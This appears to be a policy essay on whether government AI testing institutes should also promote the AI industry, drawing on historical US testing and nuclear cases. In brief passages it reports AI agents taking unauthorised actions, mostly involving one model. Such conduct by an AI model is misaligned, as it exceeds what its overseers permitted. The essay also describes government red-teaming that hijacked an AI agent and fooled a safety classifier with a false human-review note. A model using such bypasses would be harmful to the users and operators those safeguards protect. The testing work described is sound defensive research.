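AI testing meets this condition better for benefits than for dangers. AI companies and growth ministries can easily explain the benefits of a new model, so an overly gloomy tester would meet well-informed opposition. If the government's tester leaves out a danger, few outsiders can correct the omission, because few have access to unreleased models with the safeguards removed. This lack of outside correction is a better reason to keep scrutiny independent than a general belief in debate.

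### Dividing power among several bodies

An industry may also find several bodies harder to win over than one. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who might do favours for a company at the public's expense. It finds that splitting tasks and sources of information among several regulators can limit the harm each can do and make it easier to guard against secret deals. This result is not general, because it assumes that regulators make corrupt offers the company would accept whatever its private circumstances.

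In AI testing, a single office that knows how easily a model's safeguards break can keep that fact from everyone else. This is harder if a second office can run its own tests, because the company has to win over both and the first cannot promise that the weakness will stay hidden. The second office may also be more willing to investigate after an accident, since it would not be exposing its own earlier mistake.

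This argument supports having more than one tester more directly than it supports taking promotion away from the first. Two testers that both had to promote the industry might be lenient for the same reason. The argument also gives a more limited reason to separate promotion from testing, because a company and an office that does both have more to trade. The company can offer to join a partnership or support the government's position abroad, and the office can offer a gentler report. Neither side needs to state the bargain openly. A tester with no partnerships to announce has less reason to want the company's help, though it would still need access to the company's models.

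### Every agency has several goals

One objection is that every public body has many goals, and governments cannot create a new organisation for each one. Biber himself stresses this. All American federal agencies have to consider the environmental effects of what they do, limit paperwork and answer requests for information, on top of the work Congress set them up to do. Having several goals therefore cannot by itself justify separation.

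Whether to separate promotion from scrutiny depends on how the two goals affect each other. Biber distinguishes complementary goals, where work on one makes the other easier, from substitutes, where work on one makes the other harder. He expects an agency to do better when its goals are complementary.

Evidence from real agencies suggests that the type of conflict matters as well as the number of goals. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) studied a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. He links the worse performance to agencies whose staff have to both support and restrain the same people or organisations. Staff in these agencies were generally less certain how their work contributed to the agency's goals. Because the agencies may differ in other ways, the comparison does not show that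 splitting any one of them would improve its performance.

Most of a testing institute's tasks do not conflict in this sense. Running evaluations and writing guidance on how to measure AI systems help each other, because they need the same methods and people. Testing a model and telling its developer how to fix it are also complementary. Looking for backdoors in Chinese models leaves less time for testing American ones, but more staff would ease that shortage, and the work doesn't make a fault in an American model any harder to report.

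The serious conflict arises when the institute has to help and criticise the same company. The American centre may have to do this because it has a duty to oppose foreign regulation. More staff would not solve the problem, since better testing could make that duty harder to carry out. Its duty to enhance American innovation creates a similar conflict whenever an honest finding would put customers off.

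The British institute's written tasks mostly support each other. They conflict with ministers' hope for wider use of AI mainly when a fault is serious and nobody knows how to fix it. The case for separating the institute from its department is therefore weaker than the case for removing a few promotional tasks from the American institute.

Separating conflicting missions inside an organisation can also lead to poor coordination, according to Carrigan, and giving priority to some goals can lead staff to neglect the others. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a formal model of agency design, accepts that competing missions do damage but finds that one agency can still do better than two when the tasks need coordination. The conflict between promotion and scrutiny is a reason to separate them, but governments have to weigh it against these risks.

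A more political objection is that superiors may reward promotion more because they want more of it. Biber accepts that members of Congress sometimes encouraged the imbalances he describes, but replies that Congress is often dissatisfied with the results and tries to correct them. In the AI case, a president who puts American dominance first could say that the centre is carrying out his policy. An elected leader may be entitled to accept a risk for the sake of growth, but a tester that softens its findings misleads him along with everyone else. He needs an accurate account of the risk to make that choice, and a legislature needs one to judge it afterwards.

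### Who makes this argument about AI

People have applied parts of this case to AI. When Britain renamed its institute, Heidy Khlaaf demanded that safety evaluation be insulated from industry partnerships, which is close to the argument that companies and testers have too much to trade. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, that she hoped the government could put nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of shaping policy. However, she was responding to the White House's growing influence over the American centre, which is more a problem of political control than of promotion.

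Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that some members of the US House Science Committee had considered moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State. It cites two people familiar with the discussions, which it describes as preliminary, and does not name the lawmakers. Transformer explains that the Commerce Department's main mission, to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", could sometimes conflict with the centre's priority of ensuring safety.

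The lawmakers' concern follows from the theory, since a department judged on growth will tend to reward its staff for growth. But the other departments have their own interests in AI. The Department of Energy, for example, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it might not want to upset them either. The centre would also keep its promotional tasks if it moved, unless someone rewrote its remit. Removing the duty to oppose foreign regulation would deal with the sharpest conflict even if the centre stayed where it is.

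## The case for keeping promotion and scrutiny together

Much of the case for keeping promotion and scrutiny together comes from ministers and AI developers. They argue that good testing helps the industry, so promotion and scrutiny are mostly the same job. They seldom discuss which department should do what. In Biber's terms, they think the goals are complementary. If they are right, promotion should crowd out much less scrutiny than supporters of separation fear.

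### Trust and adoption

In his written statement of February 2025, published by UK Parliament, Peter Kyle began with the government's plan to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation, then said, "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents." A bank will not buy an AI system that it thinks might follow a hacker's instructions. A tester who finds the weakness and gets the developer to fix it removes a reason not to buy the system, even if the tester never thinks about sales.

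Howard Lutnick similarly paired innovation with national security standards when he relaunched the American body. The argument predates both renamings. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute under President Biden, said in a NIST release that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". According to MacKenzie, Brad Carson said in 2025 that innovation and security "must go hand in hand".

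OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a good example. In July 2025, the American centre looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Its staff found two flaws, but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, which made its customers safer and gave it a better product to sell.

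OpenAI also claims that this kind of work increases AI adoption, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible, though it holds only if customers believe the tester.

Customers have less reason to buy a model with a clean report if they suspect the tester of keeping quiet about faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in five has a serious fault, and that a tester finds 80% of these faults and never raises a false alarm. If the tester reports everything it finds, a model with a clean report has about a 5% chance of a serious fault (0.04 / 0.84). If it keeps quiet about half of what it finds, the chance is about 13% (0.12 / 0.92).

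But keeping quiet could still help sales for a while. In this example, it raises the share of models with a clean report from 84% to 92%, and customers may not learn the truth for years. A minister who wants more people to use AI before the next election may care more about those years than about the tester's reputation afterwards.

The trust argument therefore supports funding testing, even for people who mainly care about growth. But it is a poor reason to give the tester a duty to promote AI, because customers would then have grounds to doubt the tester when it reports no problems. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. It describes the agency's mission as saving lives and reducing the economic costs of crashes. Drivers' trust in the tests may well help car makers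 sell more cars, but that doesn't require the agency to have a duty to sell them.

### When the two aims coincide

Promotion and scrutiny coincide most clearly when a fault is easy to fix and the developer learns of it before an attacker does. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several such faults in its classifiers, the filters that try to block dangerous requests and answers. For example, government testers got past an early version by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material, a flaw Anthropic then patched.

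The testers also built an attack that disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack. The redesign presumably cost more than a patch, so the aims of promotion and scrutiny can coincide even when a fix is fairly expensive.

Promotion and scrutiny conflict when a fix would take too long or nobody knows how to make one. Suppose a tester finds, a week before launch, that a leading national company's model helps people make a biological weapon, and that a fix would take three months, in which time a foreign rival could launch first. A government that wants its own company to win would have a reason to prefer a vague report, even though the public would need a clear one. Companies do sometimes accept delays. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario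 Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. But Anthropic chose that delay and its length, and a company might react differently to one prompted by a government tester's finding.

A finding can also embarrass a minister. UK AISI left DSIT in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Suppose the institute found that a new AI assistant for benefit claimants could be tricked into revealing other people's records. The minister who had launched it would share the institute's interest in fixing the fault, but might not want the public to hear about it.

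### Access in return for usefulness

Testers without legal powers need developers' help, and developers are more likely to help a body that is useful to them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers more than a copy of a model. OpenAI let UK AISI see unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the internal reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so testers could keep attacking. The two teams met about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the testers' findings.

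Anthropic gave both institutes documents on how its safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses and direct access to its classifiers' scores. At critical times it was in touch with them every day.

In return, the companies got expert help. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI, and Anthropic valued the governments' knowledge of intelligence and cybersecurity. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it could not easily make the company's engineers eager to help testers break it. A tester that developers regarded as an enemy would probably get little beyond what the law required and miss faults that are hard to find from outside.

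This is a strong argument for cooperation, but it doesn't show that a tester needs a duty to promote the industry. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes two aims for this work, which are to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Neither requires the institute to help a company win customers. By September 2025, when both companies described their cooperation, the American centre had promotional duties and the British institute did not. Anthropic described giving both the same kind of access, and OpenAI listed more items shared with the British institute than with the American centre. The comparison is imperfect because some of this work began before the American centre's duties changed, but the British institute did not need a promotion mandate to get deep access.

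Usefulness does not guarantee access either. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026. That September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, leaving it out of pre-release tests for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations did get access.

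Anthropic had not explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from British pre-release testing. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, noted that a few weeks earlier the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that this report caused the decision. American policy is another possible reason, since only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though the same restriction had applied to Mythos 5, which the British did test.

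If the institute lost its access because of the report, a company may stop cooperating with a tester that embarrasses it, even a useful one. A duty to promote AI might have helped, but only by making the institute less willing to publish such a report. If American policy was the reason, the institute could not have kept its access by being more useful.

### The cost of caution

A body responsible only for safety gets the blame when something goes wrong, but no credit when people benefit from using a product earlier. Hardly anyone blames it for benefits they never had. Its officials may therefore be too cautious, a criticism some have made of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff. Supporters of a dual mandate argue that a body responsible for both safety and growth would have to confront the harm done by its own caution.

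Suppose an official can delay a product that has a probability p of causing an accident. The accident would do H in harm to the public, and the delay would deprive the public of B in benefits. The public is better off with the delay if p × H is greater than B. But if the official cares about only a fraction k of the lost benefits, they will delay whenever p × H is greater than k × B.

With H = 100 and B = 5, the public would want a delay if the risk of an accident were above 5%. An official who cares about only a fifth of the lost benefits would delay the product at any risk above 1%. This official would make the public worse off by delaying products with a risk between 1% and 5%.

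The formula also shows how a dual mandate could go wrong. If superiors reward growth so heavily that the official counts every benefit three times, the official will delay a product only when the risk is above 15%. A dual mandate improves the decision only if the official gives benefits roughly the right weight. The case for separation starts from the worry that superiors will reward promotion too much.

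David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models and hinder innovation. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article of June 2026 reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that his warning applied regardless of who oversaw the process. So he was not arguing that giving the tester promotional duties would solve the problem.

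Developers' behaviour gives the over-caution argument some support. The same article reports that OpenAI urged officials to preserve the American centre's power while security officials were gaining influence over testing. Analysts thought companies might worry that those officials would judge models too risky and slow their release. OpenAI may have expected a body in the Commerce Department to strike a fairer balance, or to test less strictly. Its head of global affairs also gave a simpler reason, saying that the centre could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies.

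The argument is weaker for AI testers than for regulators because neither institute can delay a release. An overcautious tester can still exaggerate a danger, which might frighten customers or lead a company to hold back a safe model. But the tester can report how likely a model is to help an attacker and leave someone who is responsible for both safety and growth to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk.

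Britain has created a place to weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers: a new cabinet committee, which Burnham announced in November 2026 and will chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the committee's job is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. Its members can ask the business department about the benefits and UK AISI about the dangers. The government as a whole then has to consider the benefits lost through caution, and the testers can concentrate on describing the risk accurately.

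### Closeness to power

Even an independent tester won't achieve much if nobody in government listens to it. In November 2026, after the American centre's officials began reporting informally to the White House, some people argued that being closer to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press reported this view without naming them. According to CNA, a White House official had said in October that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

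The best evidence for this argument comes from Britain. In late November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned the prime minister in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's judgement that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be good enough for much more capable systems. The warning was unwelcome news for the industry. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee, and news agencies reported it around the world. A blog post by the same two directors would probably have had far fewer readers.

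But Burnham had his own reason to publicise the letter: it supported his aim of putting AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. He might have been less keen to publish a finding that an AI system his government had bought was unsafe.

Closeness to power has also restricted publication in the United States, where Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments. Cairncross is one of the two White House officials to whom the centre's senior staff were due to report. Leaders can draw attention to a finding or suppress it, and the testers have little say in which they do.

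A mandate to promote AI doesn't clearly bring an institute more money either. The American centre has promotional duties but far less money than UK AISI, which the British government has backed with £360 million, according to the New York Times. Two institutes are too few to prove much, and Rishi Sunak's personal interest probably explains a good part of the British funding. He told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", so he seems to have valued the institute for its scrutiny.

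A better argument for a promotion mandate is that it may help a testing body survive. The American institute outlasted the Biden order behind it, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new version as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". An administration that associated safety work with censorship might have closed a body that did nothing else. Carson instead attributed the institute's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. The British institute has lasted under three prime ministers without a duty to promote AI, but none of them was as suspicious of its purpose as Lutnick was of the American institute's. If a government would otherwise have no testing body, giving it a few promotional tasks may be an acceptable compromise, provided that it can still tell developers and officials what it finds.

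## Whether a promotion mandate matters when the tester cannot block a release

A regulator that wants to please an industry can grant a licence it ought to refuse. Neither AI institute can grant licences, so some people think a promotion mandate matters little in an office that can only write reports, even if it could be a serious problem in a nuclear regulator.

### Why the mandate might not matter

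Companies usually try to win over an agency because it controls something valuable, such as a permit or an exemption from a rule. A testing institute that cannot block releases has no such permission to grant. A developer can release a model the day after a damning report, or without showing the institute the model at all, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in Britain. Companies so have less reason to pressure the tester, and a tester that favours the industry has less to offer them.

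Other people also make the decisions that affect releases. Transformer's account of how the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 is good evidence of this. The American centre seems to have run its own tests a few days before the restriction, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do. But Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders whom the president listened to. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

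The administration would probably have done the same thing if the centre had described the models more favourably or more harshly. Someone who holds this view would tell reformers to worry about the aims of the people who can restrict a model, because an ignored office would be just as easy to ignore in another department.

### How promotion could still distort the findings

A testing institute that cannot block a release can still do harm through missing or misleading information. A mandate to promote AI could distort any step of its work, from choosing a model to publishing the results.

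Publication is probably the easiest step to distort. A superior can withhold a report simply by refusing to release it, however good the work behind it, but to weaken a test he needs technically skilled staff to help or fail to notice. Critics can challenge a bad licence in court because they know it exists, but they may never hear of an unpublished report.

A tester that cannot block a release can still do a developer a favour, though a smaller one than granting a licence. Developers mention government testing in the documents they publish with new models. According to Transformer, the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. A bank that reads this will probably be reassured that government experts attacked the model before it went on sale. The document would reassure customers even more if the tester reported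 fewer or milder faults.

Testers' findings also reach bodies that do have powers. Transformer reports that UK AISI's work feeds into regulation, and the institute also works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. In the United States, a classified assessment under Executive Order 14409 determines which models the government asks to see early. These models then go to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that there are no public criteria for choosing these partners. A mistaken assessment could therefore change who gets a powerful model, and when, even though the assessors cannot stop its release.

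### What happens when a tester withholds warnings

The earlier example showed how much weaker a clean report is as evidence when a tester withholds half of its findings. The table below applies the same invented numbers to 1,000 models and adds other scenarios. Of the 200 models with a serious flaw, the tester finds 160 and misses 40.

| What happens | Warnings published | Models without a warning | Flawed models among them | Share flawed |
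|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester publishes every warning | 160 | 840 | 40 | 4.8% |
| Tester withholds half | 80 | 920 | 120 | 13.0% |
| Tester withholds all | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Tester publishes everything but detects only 40% of flaws | 80 | 920 | 120 | 13.0% |
| Tester withholds half, and developers fix all of those flaws | 80 | 920 | 40 | 4.3% |

Withholding half of the warnings has the same effect on the public as halving the tester's ability to find flaws. A government could spend years improving its tests and lose the whole benefit by withholding warnings.

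Suppose a hospital will use a model only if the chance of a serious flaw is below 10%, and the tester withholds half of its warnings. If the hospital believes that the tester publishes them all, it will accept any model without a warning and unknowingly take a 13% risk. If it knows about the withholding, it will reject all 920 models without a warning, including 800 sound ones, whose developers then lose sales because of a policy meant to help their industry.

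The last row of the table supports the view that a promotion mandate matters little. The tester can tell developers about flaws privately, and a department that wants the industry to succeed has good reason to allow this. If developers fix everything they hear about, customers are slightly better off than they would be with full publication and no repairs. But in this example, developers would have to fix about 95% of the flaws behind the withheld warnings to bring the risk back down to 4.8%.

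A promotion mandate would probably also affect which warnings the tester withholds. Suppose half of the 1,000 models are American and half are foreign, and both groups have the same rate of serious flaws. If an American tester withholds only the warnings about American models, it publishes 80 warnings about foreign models and none about American ones. An American model without a warning then has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, compared with 4.8% for a foreign one, even though the American models look safer in the published record. Checking the reports one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each published warning is true.

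All of this assumes that someone in authority wants to withhold warnings and can. Three older American bodies without enforcement power help show how realistic that assumption is.

### The battery additive AD-X2

The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, could test products but not ban them. It was part of the Department of Commerce, as NIST still is. In March 1953, the department forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, after his staff found that a powder for car batteries did not work.

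The historian Martin (2025) explains that such powders became popular because hard crystals of lead sulphate can build up inside an ageing car battery until it struggles to start an engine. Salesmen had offered cures since the early days of electric starters, and the bureau had condemned these products since 1925. Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, began selling his own version, AD-X2, in the late 1940s. It consisted mainly of Epsom salts and Glauber's salt, both familiar ingredients in such powders, but he insisted that it was different.

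The bureau normally avoided testing individual commercial products, and at first it declined to test AD-X2. Ritchie turned to Congress, and Schooley's *Allen V. Astin* counts more than 20 senators who became involved over three years. The bureau then tested AD-X2 repeatedly, once in collaboration with Ritchie, and found no benefit. Its scientists thought satisfied customers were crediting the powder for the effect of its instructions, which told them to clean the battery posts, top up the fluid and charge the battery slowly. These steps could revive a weak battery without any powder.

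The bureau's findings mattered because the Post Office relied on them when it issued a fraud order in February 1953 that stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

Sinclair Weeks, the new commerce secretary, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. President Eisenhower had promised to reduce government interference with small businessmen, and Weeks saw the case as a chance to show his support for them. He persuaded the postmaster general to suspend the fraud order, and the Commerce Department asked Astin to resign. Weeks complained that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place". Martin says in *Acid Test* that Weeks wanted friendlier leadership at the bureau.

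The American Physical Society, the Federation of American Scientists and other organisations quickly began campaigning for Astin, and nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. On 17 April, Weeks let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) is dated 16 April and carries a notice that only the Department of Commerce could release it to the public. The notice left publication to a department whose secretary disputed the results, though it did not change them.

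At Senate hearings in June, the Republican members of the small business committee asked why experienced mechanics kept buying a useless product. The chairman, Edward Thye, said repeatedly that these customers "can't be all fools". He and his colleagues thought that AD-X2 might work on the road even if it failed in the laboratory. Astin replied that a laboratory test was more informative, because staff could keep everything else the same and measure the batteries more accurately. The senators' question was reasonable, and Astin could not fully answer it without market research, which was not the bureau's job. In its final report, the committee said it was still an open question whether AD-X2 worked.

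By then Astin had largely won. Weeks announced in August that Astin would remain as director, and in October the Academy endorsed both the tests and the bureau's conduct. But the Post Office cancelled the fraud order at about the same time. It said it could not prove that Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone, and it cited the Senate committee's view that the science was unsettled. Ritchie could go on selling AD-X2 by mail, and buyers lost the protection that the bureau's tests had given them.

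This is strong evidence that a tester without powers can still come under pressure. The bureau could not stop sales, but a body with real authority acted on its findings, which made them worth attacking. The case is weaker evidence about promotion mandates. Weeks ran a department that existed to serve business, but he also had a political promise to keep and a good opinion of the product from his own company. He believed choosing the bureau's leaders was part of his job, so the pressure was political control as much as promotion.

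The physicist Gaylord Harnwell had argued in *Physics Today* that the bureau should become an independent agency if its position exposed it to commercial pressure, but it stayed in the Commerce Department. Martin thinks the scientists' victory nevertheless helped give federal science considerable autonomy for the next seven decades. If he is right, public outrage protected the bureau without reorganisation. However, the outrage began with the removal of a respected director, which newspapers could report. A quiet decision not to publish a report would be much less likely to provoke outrage.

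### The withheld letter on the Fermi reactor

Three years later, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both developed and licensed nuclear power, received a warning from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and tried to keep it confidential. The committee's experts reviewed proposed reactors and could recommend against them, but could not block them.

In 1956 it reviewed a plan by the Power Reactor Development Company to build a large fast breeder reactor, later named after Enrico Fermi, at Lagoona Beach in Michigan. A breeder is designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The technology was new, and a small experimental breeder had partly melted down the previous November. *The PRDC Controversy*, an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes what happened next.

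On 6 June the committee told the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at the site without danger to the public. It saw no facts or calculations showing that the reactor was unsafe. But it wanted many more experiments and doubted they would be finished before 1959 or 1960, when the company hoped to start operating.

Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, thought the committee should take the most cautious position on the danger and let the commissioners, "fully aware of what the risks are", decide how much risk to accept for the sake of the national programme. This resembles the proposal to let AI testers describe a danger while ministers weigh it against the benefits. Brooks's arrangement informed the commissioners of the danger, but it did not ensure that anyone outside the AEC could judge their decision.

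The letter became known partly by accident. On 28 June Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking in August, although the AEC had not decided whether to grant a construction permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the letter's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee to show why the AEC needed more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, about the letter because he feared that his colleagues would ignore its warning.

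When Anderson asked for the letter, the AEC replied that releasing advice still under review would damage its advisers' independence and make their advice less useful. It sent him a copy but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential". Anderson sent the copy back. The AEC also refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan, where the reactor was to be built. The commissioners had discussed the risk that the letter would lead to uninformed public pressure against the project.

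The argument about independence deserves some weight, because advisers may write less frankly if they know that newspapers will quote them, and an AI tester may do the same if every draft becomes public. But a senior AEC official had already given the company a copy of the letter in mid-June, so the company could read the criticism of its own reactor while the governor could not. If frank advice needed protection, it surely needed it most from the company, and secrecy did not provide that.

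The commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. One of the three, Harold Vance, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety. He said waiting "might delay a very important program". Murray asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but the others refused.

The decision was not necessarily reckless. In July the company had amended its application and promised many of the experiments that the committee wanted. The permit barred it from operating the reactor until it had solved the safety problems. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice. The governor later accepted his own advisers' view that the conditions were adequate. So the letter had an effect while it was still confidential, much as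 a private report from UK AISI can lead a developer to fix its safeguards.

The critics also had other motives. It was an election year, and Democrats and trade unions were fighting the Eisenhower administration over whether government or private companies should build power reactors. But they could not properly debate the reactor's safety without the letter. Three unions challenged the permit at the end of August 1956 and accused the AEC of suppressing the letter. In October the AEC granted them a hearing, released the letter and told Congress that asking for confidentiality "was a mistake".

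Congress then changed the law through a 1957 bill on reactor accident insurance, which the industry badly wanted. Anderson added provisions that made the safeguards committee permanent by statute, made its reports public, and required the AEC to hold a hearing on every reactor application. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, complained that publication might make the reports less candid and that putting the committee in statute would reduce the AEC's authority over it. He still advised the commissioners to support the bill because they wanted the insurance.

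Representative Chet Holifield proposed going further by forbidding the AEC to license any reactor on which the committee had reported adversely. The House overwhelmingly rejected this. The committee still had no veto, but the AEC could no longer withhold the committee's reports. This is a useful precedent for AI testing because Congress addressed the withholding of findings without turning the advisers into regulators, although it left them attached to an agency that promoted nuclear power.

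### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent others, but it cannot enforce them. Congress created it in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. It was officially independent from the start, but its funding and administrative support came through the department (Lush and Hinton, *National Transportation Safety Board*).

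The department also regulated transport, so an honest investigation might find that the department had helped cause an accident. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) shows how much there was to criticise. Early in 1974, the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the department, examined 70 shipments of hazardous materials over 60 days. About 90% of them broke the rules, with 240 violations in total. The committee blamed a shortage of inspectors and an apparent lack of interest within both government and industry.

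The department's own officials had supplied much of this evidence. Besides the aviation agency's study, the committee heard from the head of the department's hazardous materials office that about three-quarters of all such shipments violated the regulations in some way. These officials gave Congress embarrassing figures even though they worked inside the department.

Congress nevertheless removed the NTSB from the department. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-633* (1975), which contains the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, declared that no agency could properly do this work unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. Its findings explained that the NTSB had to review other agencies' rules and might have to criticise their officials. They did not cite a suppressed report or an altered conclusion. Congress was trying to prevent a conflict of interest, whereas in 1957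 it had responded to a specific scandal.

Separation took effect on 1 April 1975. The Act also barred any political party from holding more than three of the NTSB's five seats. Members served five-year terms, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Weeks could not have forced out a member of such a board merely for ignoring the market. The NTSB had to publish its accident reports and its assessments of how well other agencies prevented accidents. It could ask the transportation secretary to investigate an accident on its behalf, but not if someone alleged misconduct or neglect by the federal government.

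The Senate committee also wanted the secretary to reply in writing within 60 days to every recommendation the NTSB made to the department. He would remain free to reject the advice. Findings without legal force can still be of some use under such a rule, because a published refusal gives Congress and the press something to question.

The NTSB's recommendations appear to have had a good deal of influence. According to its *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations by August 2024, and recipients had carried out 82% of the roughly 12,700 it had closed. That is about two-thirds of all the recommendations it had issued, although some of the rest were still open. The figure counts minor and major changes equally, and some recipients might have acted anyway. It also covers all the years since 1967, so it cannot show whether independence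 increased the NTSB's influence. But it is good evidence that a body without enforcement power can still have influence worth corrupting.

The NTSB is independent, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes its heavy reliance on experts from companies with an interest in the outcome of an investigation. Some critics wanted the agency to work more with government laboratories and universities instead. An independent AI tester would face the same difficulty.

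The NTSB also provides only indirect evidence about promotion, because Congress worried mainly that investigators would hesitate to blame their own department. An AI testing institute would be in a similar position if it had to examine a system its own department had built or bought. Wanting to avoid embarrassment is different from wanting to help an industry, but it gives superiors a similar reason to withhold a finding.

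### When the mandate makes a difference

In all three cases, people with power thought the findings of a powerless body were important enough to fight over or protect. A promotion mandate therefore seems able to matter even without enforcement power, though it may make little difference under certain conditions.

A promotion mandate matters most when people outside the government would act on the findings. Motorists might have stopped buying the battery additive AD-X2, and Michigan's governor might have opposed the reactor. In AI, a bank might choose a different model. Promotion does less damage if the only reader is a developer that can fix the fault. A private report could have helped the reactor company plan better experiments, for example. But some faults can't be fixed, and a private report could not have made AD-X2 work.

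The mandate also matters when another body relies on the findings, as the Post Office did, because that body's decisions can then go wrong even if the tester has no formal role in them. A classified assessment can affect a decision in the same way, so promotional pressure can still do harm when the public doesn't see the findings. The mandate has little effect on a decision that officials would make whatever the tester told them. Transformer's account suggests that the restrictions on Mythos and Fable were close to this kind of decision.

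Finally, for a promotion mandate to do harm, someone with a promotional aim has to be able to withhold the findings. Weeks could remove a director, and his department controlled the release of the bureau's report. The AEC could keep its advisers' letter confidential until the pressure became too great. After 1957 it had to publish such letters, although it was still promoting nuclear power. A duty to publish can therefore remove much of the danger from a parent body's promotion mandate, at least once a report exists.

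A law requiring the tester to publish every report would do less about the tester's own promotion mandate than about pressure from above. The bureau, the safeguards committee and the NTSB had the job of testing, advising or investigating, and the pressure came from the bodies above them. The American AI centre has promotional duties of its own, so the bias could begin earlier, when its staff decide which models to test and how rigorously to test them. Publishing every report would not reveal the tests it never ran. None of the other three cases can show how common that problem is.

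In June 2026, officials stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments, which left its findings with a much smaller audience. Its promotion mandate may now matter less to customers because they no longer see those findings. The mandate is still a concern, since the centre would need protection from promotional pressure as soon as it could publish again.

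## How the Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power, 1946 to 1974

The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power from 1954 until January 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work. In 1956, two years into this dual role, it kept its advisers' letter on the Fermi reactor confidential. Historians have since read the AEC's internal files and can compare what officials wrote in private with what they told the public.

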